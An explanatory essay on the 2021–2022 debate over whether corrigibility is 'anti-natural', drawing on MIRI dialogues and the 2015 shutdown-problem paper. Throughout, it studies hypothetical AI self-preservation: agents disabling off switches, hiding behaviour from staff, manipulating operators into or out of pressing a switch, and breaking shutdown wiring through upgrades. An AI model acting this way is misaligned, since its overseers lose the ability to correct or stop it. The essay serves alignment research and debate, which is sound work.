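# Is corrigibility "anti-natural"? The debate between MIRI and its critics, 2021–2022

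## What is corrigibility, and who debated it in 2021 and 2022?

Corrigibility is an AI's disposition to accept correction or shutdown by its makers, without resisting or manipulating them, even if they made mistakes in building it. The term is used in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue what their makers intend. In 2021 and 2022, alignment researchers argued in writing over whether very capable AI systems could have this disposition and whether ordinary training would ever produce it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, called corrigibility "anti-natural". Most of their critics worked at DeepMind, at OpenAI or in smaller research groups.

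Suppose a hospital installs an AI to shorten its waiting list. The makers score the AI by the number of names it removes, and they give the staff an off switch. The AI finds that it can remove names fastest by making booking so tedious that sick people give up. The staff notice and go to switch it off. Shutdown would be a setback by the AI's score, because the list would start to grow again. An AI that picks its actions purely by that score therefore has a reason to hide what it is doing, persuade the staff to leave it on, or disable the switch. A corrigible AI would do none of this. It would let the staff press the switch, and it would not trick them into pressing it either.

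Yudkowsky explained what he meant by corrigibility in a written conversation with Rohin Shah, then a researcher at DeepMind, which MIRI published as *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (2022). He said he had invented the concept, asked for suggestions for a name, and picked "corrigibility". There he applied the word to whatever motivational properties would keep an AI from "wanting to kill you after you didn't build it exactly right". His candidates included shutdownability, low impact (changing little in the world beyond the task), mild optimization (settling for a good enough result), abortable planning (plans that people can call off partway), behaviorism (not modelling human minds in detail) and conservatism (staying close to what people have already approved). He added that some of these might be less anti-natural than others.

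The important part of that definition is that the makers may have made a mistake. Soares, who joined the conversation, pointed out that if an AI were certain to settle on the right goal, its makers could run it and would not need an off switch. He saw corrigibility as a way for people to survive their civilization's failure to build the AI properly on the first attempt. This is awkward because corrigibility has to work in exactly the cases where the AI's own calculations go against its makers. Soares wanted an AI that would accept changes to its own mind even when its best model of human preferences implied that the humans were about to make a big mistake by their own standards.

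Good behaviour early on does not show that an AI has this disposition. Soares gave three reasons why a young, weak AI might accept a correction. It might be corrigible, it might be pursuing what is good and happen to agree with the correction, or it might be pursuing something else and give way to avoid risking shutdown. The hospital's staff would see the same cooperation in all three cases. For Soares, part of the test is whether the AI still accepts correction once it is old and strong.

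Shah had been using the word a little differently, for an AI that learns what to aim at instead of having its makers specify the outcome. He said that people at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley had come to treat MIRI's corrigibility and that of Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, as two separate concepts. Yudkowsky looked at Christiano's essay on the subject and thought that he and Christiano meant roughly the same thing. By the next day Shah had decided that everyone had the same behaviours in mind but might want them for different purposes, MIRI to survive a failure and others to help an AI work out what people really want. A design can serve the second purpose without serving the first, and a good deal of the later argument with Shah came from that difference.

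### The terms of the argument

*Consequentialist reasoning* means choosing actions or plans by their predicted results. The term describes how a system works and is unrelated to the ethical theory of the same name. In their September 2021 conversation, Ngo and Yudkowsky used the example of a cat hunting a mouse. If the mouse moves or the room is rearranged, the cat still finds a way to catch it. Yudkowsky called the cat only a "baby consequentialist", because evolution and earlier hunts had selected much of its behavior before it saw this mouse. Humans search through imagined plans more explicitly, which he thought was part of why they have spaceships and cats do not.

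*Expected utility maximization* is the standard mathematical model of such reasoning. The agent gives every possible outcome *o* a score *U(o)*, called its utility, and picks the action *a* with the highest average score, weighting each outcome by its probability:

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*)

Suppose the hospital's AI estimates that it will remove 1,000 names if it keeps running and 100 if the staff shut it down, with a 40 percent chance of a shutdown. Leaving the switch alone gives 0.6 × 1,000 + 0.4 × 100 = 640 expected removals, while disabling it gives 1,000. The maximizer therefore disables the switch, even though nobody designed it to avoid being shut down.

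Choices are *coherent* when they do not work against each other. An agent that trades five oranges for two apples, and then the two apples for four oranges, is not coherent, because it loses an orange and gains nothing. Soares adapted this example from a similar one by Yudkowsky, and both treated it as the simplest case of a plan that works against itself.

*Instrumental convergence* is the tendency of very different goals to call for the same means. In a chat log on what anyone could still do about advanced AI, Yudkowsky used a stock line of the field, "you can't bring the coffee if you're dead." A machine that fetches coffee needs to stay switched on, and so does one that designs bridges. He argued that manipulating humans is another such means, because any system with even a rough model of what people do will find that steering them helps.

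The last term, *pivotal act*, sets the level of ability at issue. In MIRI's usage, it means an action strong enough to stop anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. Yudkowsky's example was to build self-replicating nanomachines that melt every GPU, the type of chip on which most AI runs. He said he did not plan to do this and had chosen the example because it needs about the right amount of power. The idea rests on a forecast about artificial general intelligence (AGI, an AI that can learn and reason across most domains). Yudkowsky thought that once AGI exists and can scale to dangerous levels, at best a very few actors would have it to themselves for somewhere between three months and two years. After that, someone careless would have it too. So when he calls corrigibility anti-natural, he is talking about a system that can do superhuman engineering in the open world, and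 a chess program that never resists being switched off is not evidence for or against his claim.

### Who took part, and when

Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, had been writing about the dangers of advanced AI since the early 2000s. His colleague Soares moderated the first debate and wrote the long notes that contain some of its clearest statements of MIRI's case. Richard Ngo, their first opponent, had moved to OpenAI by the time the series appeared. *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations* lists him there, Shah at DeepMind, and Christiano at the Alignment Research Center. Ajeya Cotra of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and Carl Shulman of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute also took part, mainly in sessions on how fast AI would advance, which was also the subject of Christiano's 2021 sessions with Yudkowsky. Christiano gave his main answer on corrigibility after Yudkowsky published "AGI Ruin",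 a numbered list of reasons to expect catastrophe, in June 2022. DeepMind's alignment researchers gave their opinions of the list that August.

| Text | Conversation held | Published | Main voices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat log on AGI interventions (Yudkowsky) | early September 2021 | 11 November 2021 | Yudkowsky, mostly anonymous guests |
| Ngo dialogue (Ngo and Yudkowsky) | 5–12 September 2021 | November 2021 | Ngo, Yudkowsky, Soares |
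| Shah dialogue (Shah and Yudkowsky) | 6–14 November 2021 | 28 February 2022 | Shah, Yudkowsky, Soares, Ngo |
| "AGI Ruin" | – | June 2022 | Yudkowsky |
| Reply to "AGI Ruin" | – | 19 June 2022 | Christiano |
| Opinions on "AGI Ruin" | – | August 2022 | DeepMind's alignment researchers |

The dates of the conversations come from MIRI's index of the series. MIRI (2021) posted the interventions log on 11 November. Bensinger, the series editor, writes in *2021 MIRI Conversations* that the log came out shortly before the series. MIRI's *February 2022 Newsletter* (2022), dated 1 March, announced that the last logs, including Shah's, had gone up the day before.

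The gap between the two sets of dates affects who was answering whom. When Ngo argued in September, he had none of the other texts to respond to. Shah had already read the Ngo transcript, which was not yet public, when he spoke with Yudkowsky on 6 November. That transcript is not entirely from September, because Yudkowsky added comments to it on 5 and 6 November. Shah's summary of the Ngo debate appeared in January 2022, in the edition of his Alignment Newsletter released as a podcast on the 23rd (Shah 2022). Yudkowsky's emails objecting to parts of the draft summary were published only with the Shah dialogue, five weeks later. The series ended on 2 March with a public question session, *AI views and disagreements AMA* (2022), in which the researchers spoke for themselves and not for their employers.

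These are lightly edited chat logs, so using them as evidence takes some care. People typed quickly and at odd hours, and Shah suspected that he had mixed up two senses of "corrigibility" partly because it was late. Yudkowsky asked readers not to report anything in the Ngo dialogue as his "main" argument, because he had tailored his answers to Ngo's questions and would have answered someone else differently. Soares added that Yudkowsky considered the points about consequentialism obvious background. They filled so many pages because people in the field kept disagreeing with them.

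### Three readings of the claim

The claim is that the patterns of thought that make a planner effective also push it towards resisting correction, so a highly capable AI will not be corrigible unless its makers know how to make it so. Yudkowsky put it more briefly in the interventions log, where he said that corrigibility "runs counter to convergence and indeed coherence". This can be read as at least three different claims.

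The first claim is that a corrigible and highly capable AI is impossible, which Yudkowsky denied more than once. He told his guests in the interventions log that there could in principle be an AGI that was a superhuman engineer of proteins and nanosystems, corrigible enough not to want to improve itself, and worse than a human at manipulation because its makers had asked it not to think much about the subject. He also told Ngo that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future, one could even write a superintelligence that believes 2 + 2 = 5. Describing a possible mind that is both highly capable and corrigible therefore does not by itself contradict him.

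On the second reading, corrigibility is incompatible with the formal model of expected utility maximization. Yudkowsky told Shah that MIRI's researchers and various workshop guests had looked for a sensible generalization of expected utility that would describe an AI that lets people shut it down but doesn't try to make them do so, and had not found one. The 2015 paper "Corrigibility" reports one such attempt. Soares said the aim had been to show that the conflict was only superficial, and that "we failed." An unsuccessful search by people who wanted it to succeed is some evidence of incompatibility, but it is much weaker than a proof that no such agent exists, and it is relevant to real AI systems only to the extent that they resemble the model.

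The third reading, which Soares spelled out for Ngo, is that corrigibility is unlikely to arise by default. On his account, Yudkowsky believed that an AI could have almost any safety property, but that many of the desirable ones require a mastery of minds that would take worryingly long to acquire. Yudkowsky then insisted that the default was a strong one. He thought an AI trained to be corrigible would tend to lose that property as it grew more capable, whereas a chess program doesn't speak Welsh only because nobody trained it to. If developers trained a young AGI to answer that 2 + 2 = 5 in a few special contexts and then scaled it up, he expected its general grasp of arithmetic to override the exception. He predicted the same for an AI trained, while it was still weak, not to manipulate people.

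Most of the real disagreement was over this third reading, particularly its strength. Shah thought that an AI trained on human judgments in safe settings might or might not stay safe in dangerous ones, and he could not see why Yudkowsky was so confident that it would not. The time limit also matters, because "not by default" is close to "no" if humanity has two years and one try. A reader who expects decades, or expects people to survive a first failure, can fully accept the default claim and be much less alarmed. Soares conceded that "you can't" was a fair enough abbreviation for saying that a property does not arise by default and that nobody is on course to master it in time. But he wrote that, for anyone who accepted the rest of the argument, the longer wording marked the difference between "describing the current playing field and laying down to die".

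## What did the failed attempts to design an off switch show?

Yudkowsky's belief that corrigibility is anti-natural came partly from trying to design it and failing. He told Shah in November 2021 that "a bunch of the reason" for it was MIRI's earlier work on particular problems, where neither MIRI nor anyone else had found a solution that did not conflict with coherence. The best documented of these is the shutdown problem, which is how to design an effective agent that neither prevents nor causes the pressing of its off switch. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Armstrong, 2015) stated the problem mathematically and tested one promising solution, based on an idea from Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

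They studied shutdown because it is the crudest form of correction, and an agent that cannot handle it correctly is unlikely to accept subtler changes to its goals. They did not expect anyone to fit a literal switch of this kind to a real AI. A simple program that stops when someone presses a button is easy to write, but a clever enough agent could consider disabling the shutdown code, blocking access to the button, persuading the programmers not to press it, or building a second agent that has no button.

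Soares and colleagues rejected two simple remedies before they reached any mathematics. One was to penalize the agent for deceiving people or blocking the switch. An agent that gains from its programmers' false beliefs would then look for ways of influencing them that the penalty's definition of deception happens to miss. They thought it a mistake to build a system that runs such a search at all, even if it was sure to find nothing, and compared the penalty to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns the bread. The other remedy was to leave the agent unsure of its own goal. Suppose the programmers tell it to maximize people's inner satisfaction, whatever that turns out to require. It would want to learn whether opiates or stimulants work better, and it would still resist anyone who tried to switch it off to stop the drugging. (Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, or CIRL,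 in which an AI learns a human's goal from the human's behaviour, is a later and more careful form of this second idea.)

### Two scores and a switch

The model has three steps. The agent acts, the programmers either press the switch or leave it, and the agent, having seen which, acts once more. The programmers start with two utility functions. The normal one, Uₙ, is their first attempt at writing down what they want, and it may be wrong in ways they cannot foresee. Soares and colleagues give the example of a genetic algorithm that two researchers had set to designing an oscillator. One of its solutions turned the tracks of the circuit board into a radio, which picked up oscillating signals from nearby computers. The shutdown function, Uₛ, rewards shutting down. The problem is to combine the two into a single function U so that an agent maximizing it meets five requirements:

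1. It shuts down if someone presses the switch.
2. It has no incentive to prevent a press.
3. It has no incentive to press the switch itself, or to get someone else to press it.
4. It builds helpers and successors only if they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise, it maximizes Uₙ.

The obvious way to combine the functions is to use Uₙ if the programmers don't press the switch and Uₛ if they do. Suppose an agent built this way gets a utility of 10 for finishing its task and 0 for shutting down. If it leaves the switch alone, there is a 0.5 chance that the programmers press it. Disabling the switch prevents a press but reduces the agent's utility by 1. Leaving the switch alone then has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, while disabling it has a utility of 10 − 1 = 9, so the agent disables it.

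It may seem that the programmers only need to give shutdown a better score. Taken alone, Uₛ would not change: an agent that has seen a press prefers shutting down to carrying on whether shutdown scores 0 or 20, as long as carrying on scores less. Once the programmers combine Uₛ with Uₙ, however, the size of the score matters. Soares and colleagues prove that for any costly action that makes a press less likely, there is a threshold below which the agent takes it:

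threshold = value of tampering − (chance of no press without tampering × cost of tampering) ÷ (drop in the chance of a press)

With the numbers above, this is 9 − (0.5 × 1) ÷ 0.5 = 8. If shutdown scores less than 8, the agent disables the switch.

A second theorem covers the case where shutdown scores too high. If shutdown scores 20, leaving the switch alone is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 15 and pressing it is worth 20, so the agent presses its own switch and never does the task. The result is worse if the agent cannot reach the switch, because it may then deliberately do harm to make the programmers press it.

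Goldstein (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, defends building an AI whose goal is to be shut down. If such an AI escaped human control and got hold of its off switch, it would press it and do no further harm. The shutdown would also serve as a tripwire, alerting people to how capable the AI had become. Goldstein argues that the 2015 worry that it would manipulate people into shutting it down is not so serious. Even if that is right, the proposal deliberately gives up the third requirement, so it does not show how to build the agent that Soares and colleagues wanted.

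Between 8 and 10, the example agent has no reason to prevent a press or cause one. Soares and colleagues suggest 10, the best result available without a press. The range exists only because disabling the switch lowers the agent's payoff in this example. As that loss shrinks, the lower limit rises towards 10, and a clever agent will usually find ways to tamper with little loss.

### Paying the agent not to care

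A score of 10 that the programmers set by hand will not stay right for long. If the agent wins a lottery, carrying on becomes worth more than 10 and it has a reason to protect itself. If its plans go badly, it would sooner be off. So Soares and colleagues turned to a variation on Armstrong's idea, utility indifference, which adjusts the agent's scores so that it expects to do equally well whether or not it is shut down. Writing *a*₁ for the first action, *o* for what the agent observes and *a*₂ for its last action, they define:

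U(*a*₁, *o*, *a*₂) = Uₙ(*a*₁, *o*, *a*₂) if there is no press

U(*a*₁, *o*, *a*₂) = Uₛ(*a*₁, *o*, *a*₂) + *f*(*a*₁) if there is a press

*f*(*a*₁) = E[Uₙ | no press; *a*₁] − E[Uₛ | press; *a*₁]

E stands for the average the agent expects, given the condition after the bar and its first action. The correction term *f* adds the score the agent would have expected without a press and subtracts the score it expects from shutting down. In the example, *f* is 10 − 0 = 10. Leaving the switch alone is now worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (0 + 10) = 10, against 9 for disabling it, so the agent leaves it alone. The agent also shuts down when told to, because the correction depends only on the first action. It is already fixed by the time the switch is pressed, so the agent does whatever Uₛ ranks highest.

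This is real progress, because Soares and colleagues prove that the agent will not give up anything, however small, merely to change the chance of a press. But the correction also causes a problem. It makes the branch with a press worth exactly as much as the branch without one, so the average of the two is the same whatever the chance of a press, and equals what the agent would expect if nobody were ever going to press the switch. Until a press comes, the agent therefore behaves exactly like a maximizer of Uₙ that is certain no press will come.

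The table applies the formula to four choices. The calculation for the upgrade assumes that Uₛ is −1,000 if the agent keeps running after the button is pressed.

| Choice | Value if no press comes | Uₛ if a press comes | Correction *f* | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the switch alone | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Disable the switch, at a cost of 1 | 9 | no press can come | – | 9 |
| Take an upgrade worth 0.1 that breaks the switch | 10.1 | −1,000 | 1,010.1 | 10.1 |
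| Pay 0.9 for a ticket worth 1 if no press ever comes | 10.1 | 0 | 10.1 | 10.1 |

The upgrade makes the agent slightly better at its task but happens to break the wiring behind the switch, so the programmers can still press it but nothing stops. The agent has no incentive to break the switch, but it takes the upgrade because the correction grows by just enough to cancel the 1,000 it would lose. It would do the same if the loss were a million, so the design fails the fourth requirement completely. Soares and colleagues give the example of an agent that writes control software for heavy machinery on a building site. The agent leaves out the ability to halt the machines on command if including it takes any extra time or computing power.

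The ticket shows a different fault. The chance of a press is 0.5, so the ticket is worth 0.5, and an ordinary bettor who paid 0.9 for it would lose 0.4 on average. The agent knows the odds but buys the ticket anyway, because the ticket always pays in the only branch that affects its choices. Anyone who understands the design can take the agent's money by selling it such tickets.

The most troubling case in the paper involves a coin toss. Suppose the task is worth 10 if the coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. An agent that only watches the toss expects 5. But it could build a small arm that presses the switch whenever the coin lands tails. Then, if no press comes, the coin must have landed heads, so the agent's expected score is 10 and it builds the arm. It treats a commitment to shut itself down after bad news as a way of preventing the bad news. This works however unlikely the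 favoured outcome is, and an agent that cannot reach its switch might commit to doing something destructive after bad news so that the programmers press the switch. Conversely, if the programmers tend to shut the agent down when it thinks things are going very well, it has a reason to change the programmers. The design therefore fails the second and third requirements, although the earlier theorem had seemed to secure both.

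### Other designs from the same period

The 2015 paper covers only this one approach. Soares told Shah that a "host of ideas raised and shot down in that era" were left out of the paper, probably because they came later. Arbital's *Utility indifference*, a page in an online encyclopedia of mathematics and AI alignment, describes several. It traces the upgrade problem to the minus sign in the correction term, a fault that Yudkowsky and Fallenstein had found in Armstrong's original version. Because of that sign, anything that damages the agent's prospects under Uₛ makes the correction larger, so the page's rule of thumb is "never put a negative sign in front of a utility function."

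A second design has no correction term. The agent weighs Uₙ and Uₛ in a fixed proportion, say 75 to 25, as if the chance of a press were 0.25 whatever it did. This was meant to remove any reason for the agent to try to change that chance. But the problem with the coin and the arm recurs. The agent could buy a lottery ticket and commit to pressing the switch if the ticket lost. Because it still treats the chance of a press as 0.25, it would conclude that the ticket has a 75 percent chance of winning.

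Chris Olah and Jessica Taylor proposed an agent whose assumed chance of a press would match the real one. The agent looks for an action that is best if the chance of a press is *q*, and that actually makes the chance *q*. In a simple version of this rule, there may be no such action. Suppose an asteroid has a 99 percent chance of hitting the Earth and the agent starts by assuming a 10 percent chance of a press. Its best move is to commit to pressing the switch if the asteroid hits, because that appears to cut the chance of a hit to 10 percent. But this commitment makes the real chance of a press 99 percent. At 99 percent, committing to press if the asteroid misses looks better, which makes a press unlikely again, and the cycle repeats. In Olah and Taylor's full proposal, the agent reasons about the press as if an outside intervention had set it, which removes its link to the asteroid. Arbital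 reports a suspicion, but no proof, that this fails because such an agent would end up giving the actual world a probability of almost zero.

In most of these designs, the agent uses the switch in a way nobody intended. It scores worlds with a press differently from worlds without one, so it gains by arranging which events coincide with a press. The failures are more informative than their number alone suggests, because a new design of the same general kind will probably have the same fault. We can infer much less from them about an agent that does not switch between two scores.

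### How much a failed search can prove

In the exchange with Shah where he conceded that MIRI had failed, Soares sorted the failures into three kinds. Some designs gave the AI undesirable preferences, such as wanting to convince people to shut it down whenever it was doing less well than it might. Some gave it beliefs that others could exploit, so that it would bet at unreasonable odds on never being shut down. Others were not corrigible in the first place. His example was an AI that prefers to scan a person's brain destructively despite that person's protests, and then learns nothing from the protests of the person's coworkers because it can consult the scan. The coin and the ticket are examples of the first two kinds. The brain scan example concerns an AI that learns what people want, and it has no counterpart in the off-switch example.

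The mathematics is not in doubt. *A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility*, which explains the 2015 results in simpler notation, stresses that they follow straightforwardly from expected utility maximization and rely on no esoteric ideas. The results show that this particular way of combining two utility functions does not work. Soares and colleagues claimed little more at the time. They thought it possible that no simple combination of that form could work. They suspected that the coin problem might be solved by a different way of reasoning about hypothetical events, and they found the upgrade problem "trickier to fix". In *New paper*, MIRI's 2014 announcement of the work, they described the problem as "wide-open". The theorems alone do not justify the much stronger word "anti-natural".

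Some of the difficulty also came from the requirements. An agent that acts exactly like a maximizer of Uₙ until someone presses the switch has to take the upgrade, because a true maximizer of Uₙ would. The fifth requirement, read strictly, therefore rules out the fourth. Soares and colleagues saw this and asked how much time and effort an agent should spend to keep its switch working. "Any amount" is a bad answer, since the agent might use all its resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down. There is no agreed answer, but this is a gap in the specification that could remain even if powerful planning and corrigibility were perfectly compatible.

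Shah objected that the paper seemed to impose corrigibility "from the outside" on a system that already had some other goal, when one might instead look for a goal that was corrigible in itself. A commenter on the Arbital page similarly complained that utility indifference treats the symptoms of a lack of intellectual humility without supplying the humility. The commenter thought two more natural routes would probably work if people could solve the rest of the problem of controlling AI: a principled way for an AI to handle uncertainty about what it should value, and an AI that takes over its users' own preferences about when to shut it down. Neither had been built, so these proposals do not show that MIRI was wrong, but they do show that the off-switch designs had left many possible approaches unexplored.

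The people who tried to design an off switch were a small group working mostly within one formal framework. They would probably have failed whether the problem had no solution or had one that required a new idea. Their failure is therefore better evidence that the problem is hard than that it cannot be solved.

Yudkowsky put more weight on the workshops than this. Commenting on the Ngo dialogue in September 2021, he described a roomful of people who spent several days inventing ever more complicated designs, all of which failed. This was part of why he called the default strong. He also wrote that people outside MIRI occasionally published papers claiming to have solved the problem, but that MIRI had already considered all of these "solutions" and dismissed them because they would not scale to powerful agents.

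In November Yudkowsky added the example of a system that learns only from situations it has already been in and cannot plan for anything new. Its makers choose not to update it on shutdowns, then announce that it has not learned to avoid them. He named no paper, but the description fits work by Laurent Orseau and Armstrong on what they called interruptibility. They studied reinforcement learning agents, which learn from rewards, and asked whether an agent would learn to avoid a button that forces it to do nothing for a few rounds. One common type, the Q-learner, does not. It values each situation by the best that could follow from it, so an interruption never lowers the value it assigns to the situation before. Another type, SARSA, learns from the rewards it actually gets and can learn to avoid interruptions, but a small change to the algorithm makes it ignore them.

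According to Arbital, these agents are easy to interrupt because they are blind to interruption. An AI that understands what an off switch does could see that a shutdown would interfere with its goals without ever experiencing one. Yudkowsky's reply is therefore convincing against this kind of result, though the Arbital page also notes that Orseau and Armstrong do not seem to have claimed more for it, and that the press reported it as a general solution. His claim about all the other outside proposals is harder to judge. Anyone can check the 2015 theorems line by line, but in the dialogue Yudkowsky did not list the ideas that the workshops had rejected or say why each one failed, so readers have to take his word that those ideas covered everything published since.

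In September, Yudkowsky told Ngo that there might be no way to make people see why corrigibility is unnatural, except to have them try to design an agent with a shutdown button and show them how each attempt fails. He knew that this exercise had a more basic weakness as an argument, which was that it only works within the framework of expected utility. People who had been through it tended to reply that they would build an agent that was good at its job and did not use explicit utilities at all. Yudkowsky thought this reply missed the point, because in his view whatever makes any agent effective has the same underlying structure as the formal model, whether or not anyone has written down a utility function for it. Later researchers have taken up versions of the reply, with agents that care about more than outcomes or that do not rank every pair of outcomes.

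## Why did Yudkowsky and Soares say that good planning works against corrigibility?

In the September 2021 dialogue with Ngo, Yudkowsky and Soares tried to describe what effective agents have in common without relying on utility functions. What they said about corrigibility runs through a week of chat messages and notes, often in answer to Ngo's questions, and Yudkowsky offered it as one point among many. Put in order, the argument has five steps:

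1. To stop everyone else from building an AI that destroys the world, someone needs a plan that steers events to a narrow target, through a complicated world and past many obstacles.
2. A plan that can do this includes ways of noticing when something has pushed events off course, and of correcting for it.
3. People who shut the AI down or change its goal also push events off course.
4. A corrigible AI therefore needs plans that correct for almost every kind of interference but not for this kind.
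5. Training that makes an AI better at planning strengthens its general tendency to correct for interference. It will not leave that exception in place unless the developers know how to protect it.

The first four steps are about plans, whoever or whatever makes them. The last is a prediction about training.

### Plans that reach a narrow target

Yudkowsky thought the plan must be difficult because people could already carry out an easy one. He joked that he could write a one-line program that prints "Hey Richard, go save the world!" Its output is a high-level plan and perfectly safe, but useless because all the difficult work remains to be done. In his view, the danger came from how hard an AI has to work to find a plan, whatever form the plan takes.

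Yudkowsky was willing to drop this conclusion for easier tasks. He gave the example of aliens who promise to save humanity in return for a machine-checkable proof of one hard theorem. He thought a fairly shallow system might find the proof by memorizing a great many patterns, and said that in this case he would immediately pursue that line of research. But he knew of no pivotal act that consisted only of proving theorems.

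Soares gave a more everyday example, a plan for becoming rich and admired by founding a company in Silicon Valley. Most such plans would fail and do little harm. But a plan that succeeded almost every time anyone used it would have to handle whatever might go wrong, which would include spotting competitors, finding their weak points better than any human could, and putting pressure on them. Soares found such a plan frightening regardless of who or what had written it, because the same kind of course correction could keep a plan on target for a much worse goal.

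He later wrote in *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting* (2023) that an AI "wants" an outcome, in a purely behavioural sense, if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles. Nobody would say that an ordinary blender wants to blend apples, but people might start to talk about its goals if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, loaded itself with apples and plugged itself in, whatever was going on inside it.

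A written plan could not cover every obstacle in advance. In an earlier comment, which a reader quoted under the post, Soares gave the example of a biologist who tries to write down what to do after every possible experimental result. The list would be impossibly long, and the biologist would have to invent theories to explain results that never occur. It takes much less work to have the biologist think about the results as they come in. Chess is similar, since no program can list all its moves at the start of a game. An AI that carries out a long project therefore has to keep replanning. Soares had said in 2021 that adding people to the process does not change the argument. If an AI and a human committee replan together and the project still reliably reaches its target, the AI and the committee together correct for interference.

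### The time machine and the cat

Yudkowsky wanted to dispel the common picture of a dangerous AI as having a hostile or ambitious personality. He had told people to imagine a paperclip maximizer, the field's standard example of a powerful AI with a pointless goal, as a broken time machine instead of a mind. Whatever the machine outputs leads to more paperclips later. Ngo recognized this as a version of Yudkowsky's older idea of an "outcome pump", a device that selects, from all possible futures, one in which a given outcome happens.

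If killing the people who built an outcome pump would lead to more paperclips, the outputs that lead to the most paperclips may include ones that kill them, even though the pump has no survival instinct and no opinion of them. Yudkowsky called this "a fact about reality, not a fact about paperclip maximizers". Outputs that keep people away from an off switch may be included for the same reason.

The idea came from an unpublished time-travel story Yudkowsky had written. In the story, the universe had to stay consistent, so events had to unfold in a way that sent the traveller back to cause them. The loop killed the time machine's builders only because they would otherwise have stopped the traveller from going or closed it too early. Yudkowsky said that he had already thought about human intelligence and evolution as examples of powerful optimization, and that this third example finally made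 him see what they had in common.

He accepted that a real AI would be much weaker than a time machine and could not, for instance, pick the winning numbers in a truly random lottery. He meant the comparison to stop people from assuming that an AI would miss a strategy they could see. The comparison also shows convincingly that an AI could resist shutdown without anything like a fear of death. But the imaginary machine searches only for paperclips, so it cannot show whether an AI that does useful work has to search for outcomes in the same way.

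Yudkowsky used the example of a cat hunting mice to argue that conclusions about idealized planners apply, at least roughly, to real systems. Ngo asked whether most of a cat's consequentialist reasoning happens between the part of its brain that sees the mouse and the part that moves its legs. Yudkowsky replied that no single part obviously does the searching. Evolution and earlier hunts had tuned many parts to work together to catch mice, though most of them don't search for anything. Someone who inspected the cat's neurons one by one and found no planner would be wrong to conclude that the cat doesn't plan. He compared people who say their AI has no explicit utilities to engineers who think thermodynamics doesn't apply to their engine because it isn't the idealized engine in the textbook.

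The same applies to the trades in apples and oranges. Training that stops an agent from losing an orange this way makes the agent's choices a little more coherent, even if the training contains no formula for the value of fruit. Yudkowsky compared this to arithmetic, where each step in a long calculation follows only local rules and the final answer is still correct. Soares compared it to a mental map of a maze, which matches the real maze only to the extent that its walls depend on walls the person has observed. He said that a plan likewise avoids working against itself only to the extent that it behaves as if consistent preferences governed it.

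Soares added that the mathematical results do not determine what those preferences are. He meant this as a warning, since a perfectly coherent plan can have a terrible goal. But it also means that an agent that never loses an orange might still prefer to switch off when someone asks. Accepting a shutdown is self-defeating only if all the agent's preferences are about what happens afterwards, and the trades do not show that they must be.

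### The laser

On 12 September, Soares wrote some notes to check that Ngo had understood the reasoning, and they contain the clearest statement of why planning and corrigibility conflict. He compared a good plan to a laser beam, which can stay narrow and strong over a long distance because its light waves are in step. The actions in a good plan similarly support one another, and together they force history into a narrow range of outcomes. By contrast, he expected that if someone asked GPT-3, then OpenAI's best-known language model, how to save the world, it would overlook the circumstances and suggest some actions that were impossible and others that undid each other.

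A laser that has to hit a small, distant target needs some way of refocusing when there is fog and of redirecting itself when there are mirrors in the way. Soares then compared a shutdown to people scattering the beam, and a change to the AI's goals to people putting up mirrors. The makers want opposite responses to what is physically the same event:

| What happens to the beam | What it stands for | What the makers want |
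|---|---|---|
| Fog scatters it | An obstacle weakens the plan | Refocus and continue |
| A mirror turns it aside | Something pushes events off course | Redirect and continue |
| People scatter it | The makers shut the AI down | Let the beam scatter |
| People put up a mirror | The makers change the AI's goal | Follow the new direction |

The makers are therefore asking for what Soares called "a very unnatural sort of object", one that stays on course in a huge range of circumstances but doesn't correct for a few particular things that people might do. Soares acknowledged that he was straining the analogy.

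Yudkowsky replied that evening, in capitals, that it was a good one. He said it conveyed, at least to him, why corrigibility is "moderately strongly contrary to and not just an orthogonal property of" a powerful generator of plans. Two properties are orthogonal when having one makes no difference to having the other. For example, whether a planner writes in Welsh or English has little effect on the quality of its plans, so its makers can choose either language. Yudkowsky thought corrigibility would be harder to add, because the makers would be working against the same planning ability that made the AI useful. He also said that he already knew why this was true, so his reply confirms that Soares had described his view correctly but gives no independent reason to believe it.

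The laser example explains only why a planner would resist a shutdown, but a corrigible AI must also not provoke one. In a chat about AGI interventions earlier that month, which MIRI posted in November, Yudkowsky told a guest that corrigibility was "anti-natural" because it was incredibly hard to combine coherent planning that lets somebody else shut the AI off with having no incentive to manipulate them into doing it. He called this "the hardest part to explain". The off-switch designs had run into the same difficulty, and Yudkowsky described coherent planning as having a "consistent utility function", so he was still drawing on the formal model.

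### What training is likely to produce

The arguments so far don't rule out training an AI to make an exception for its operators. Yudkowsky had several reasons to doubt that this would work, which came up when Ngo suggested obedience as a goal. Ngo thought it was as plausible for a mind to aim roughly at obedience as at making paperclips. He expected that training an AI on a large amount of data that rewarded obedience would give it a constraint about as strong as the human survival instinct.

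Yudkowsky asked whether Ngo meant an instinct for obedience as strong as the human instinct to explicitly maximize inclusive genetic fitness, which is roughly the number of copies of one's genes in later generations. Humans have no such instinct, although evolution selected them for genetic fitness. They want things like food and sex, which used to go along with having descendants. Yudkowsky expected that training an AI for obedience would similarly make it want things that merely went along with obedience during training. Ngo replied that our ancestors could not understand the concept of genetic fitness. This is a reasonable answer, because a capable AI would presumably understand obedience. Yudkowsky's worry also applies to any goal that developers try to train into an AI, so it does not show that training an AI to be obedient is harder than training it to make paperclips.

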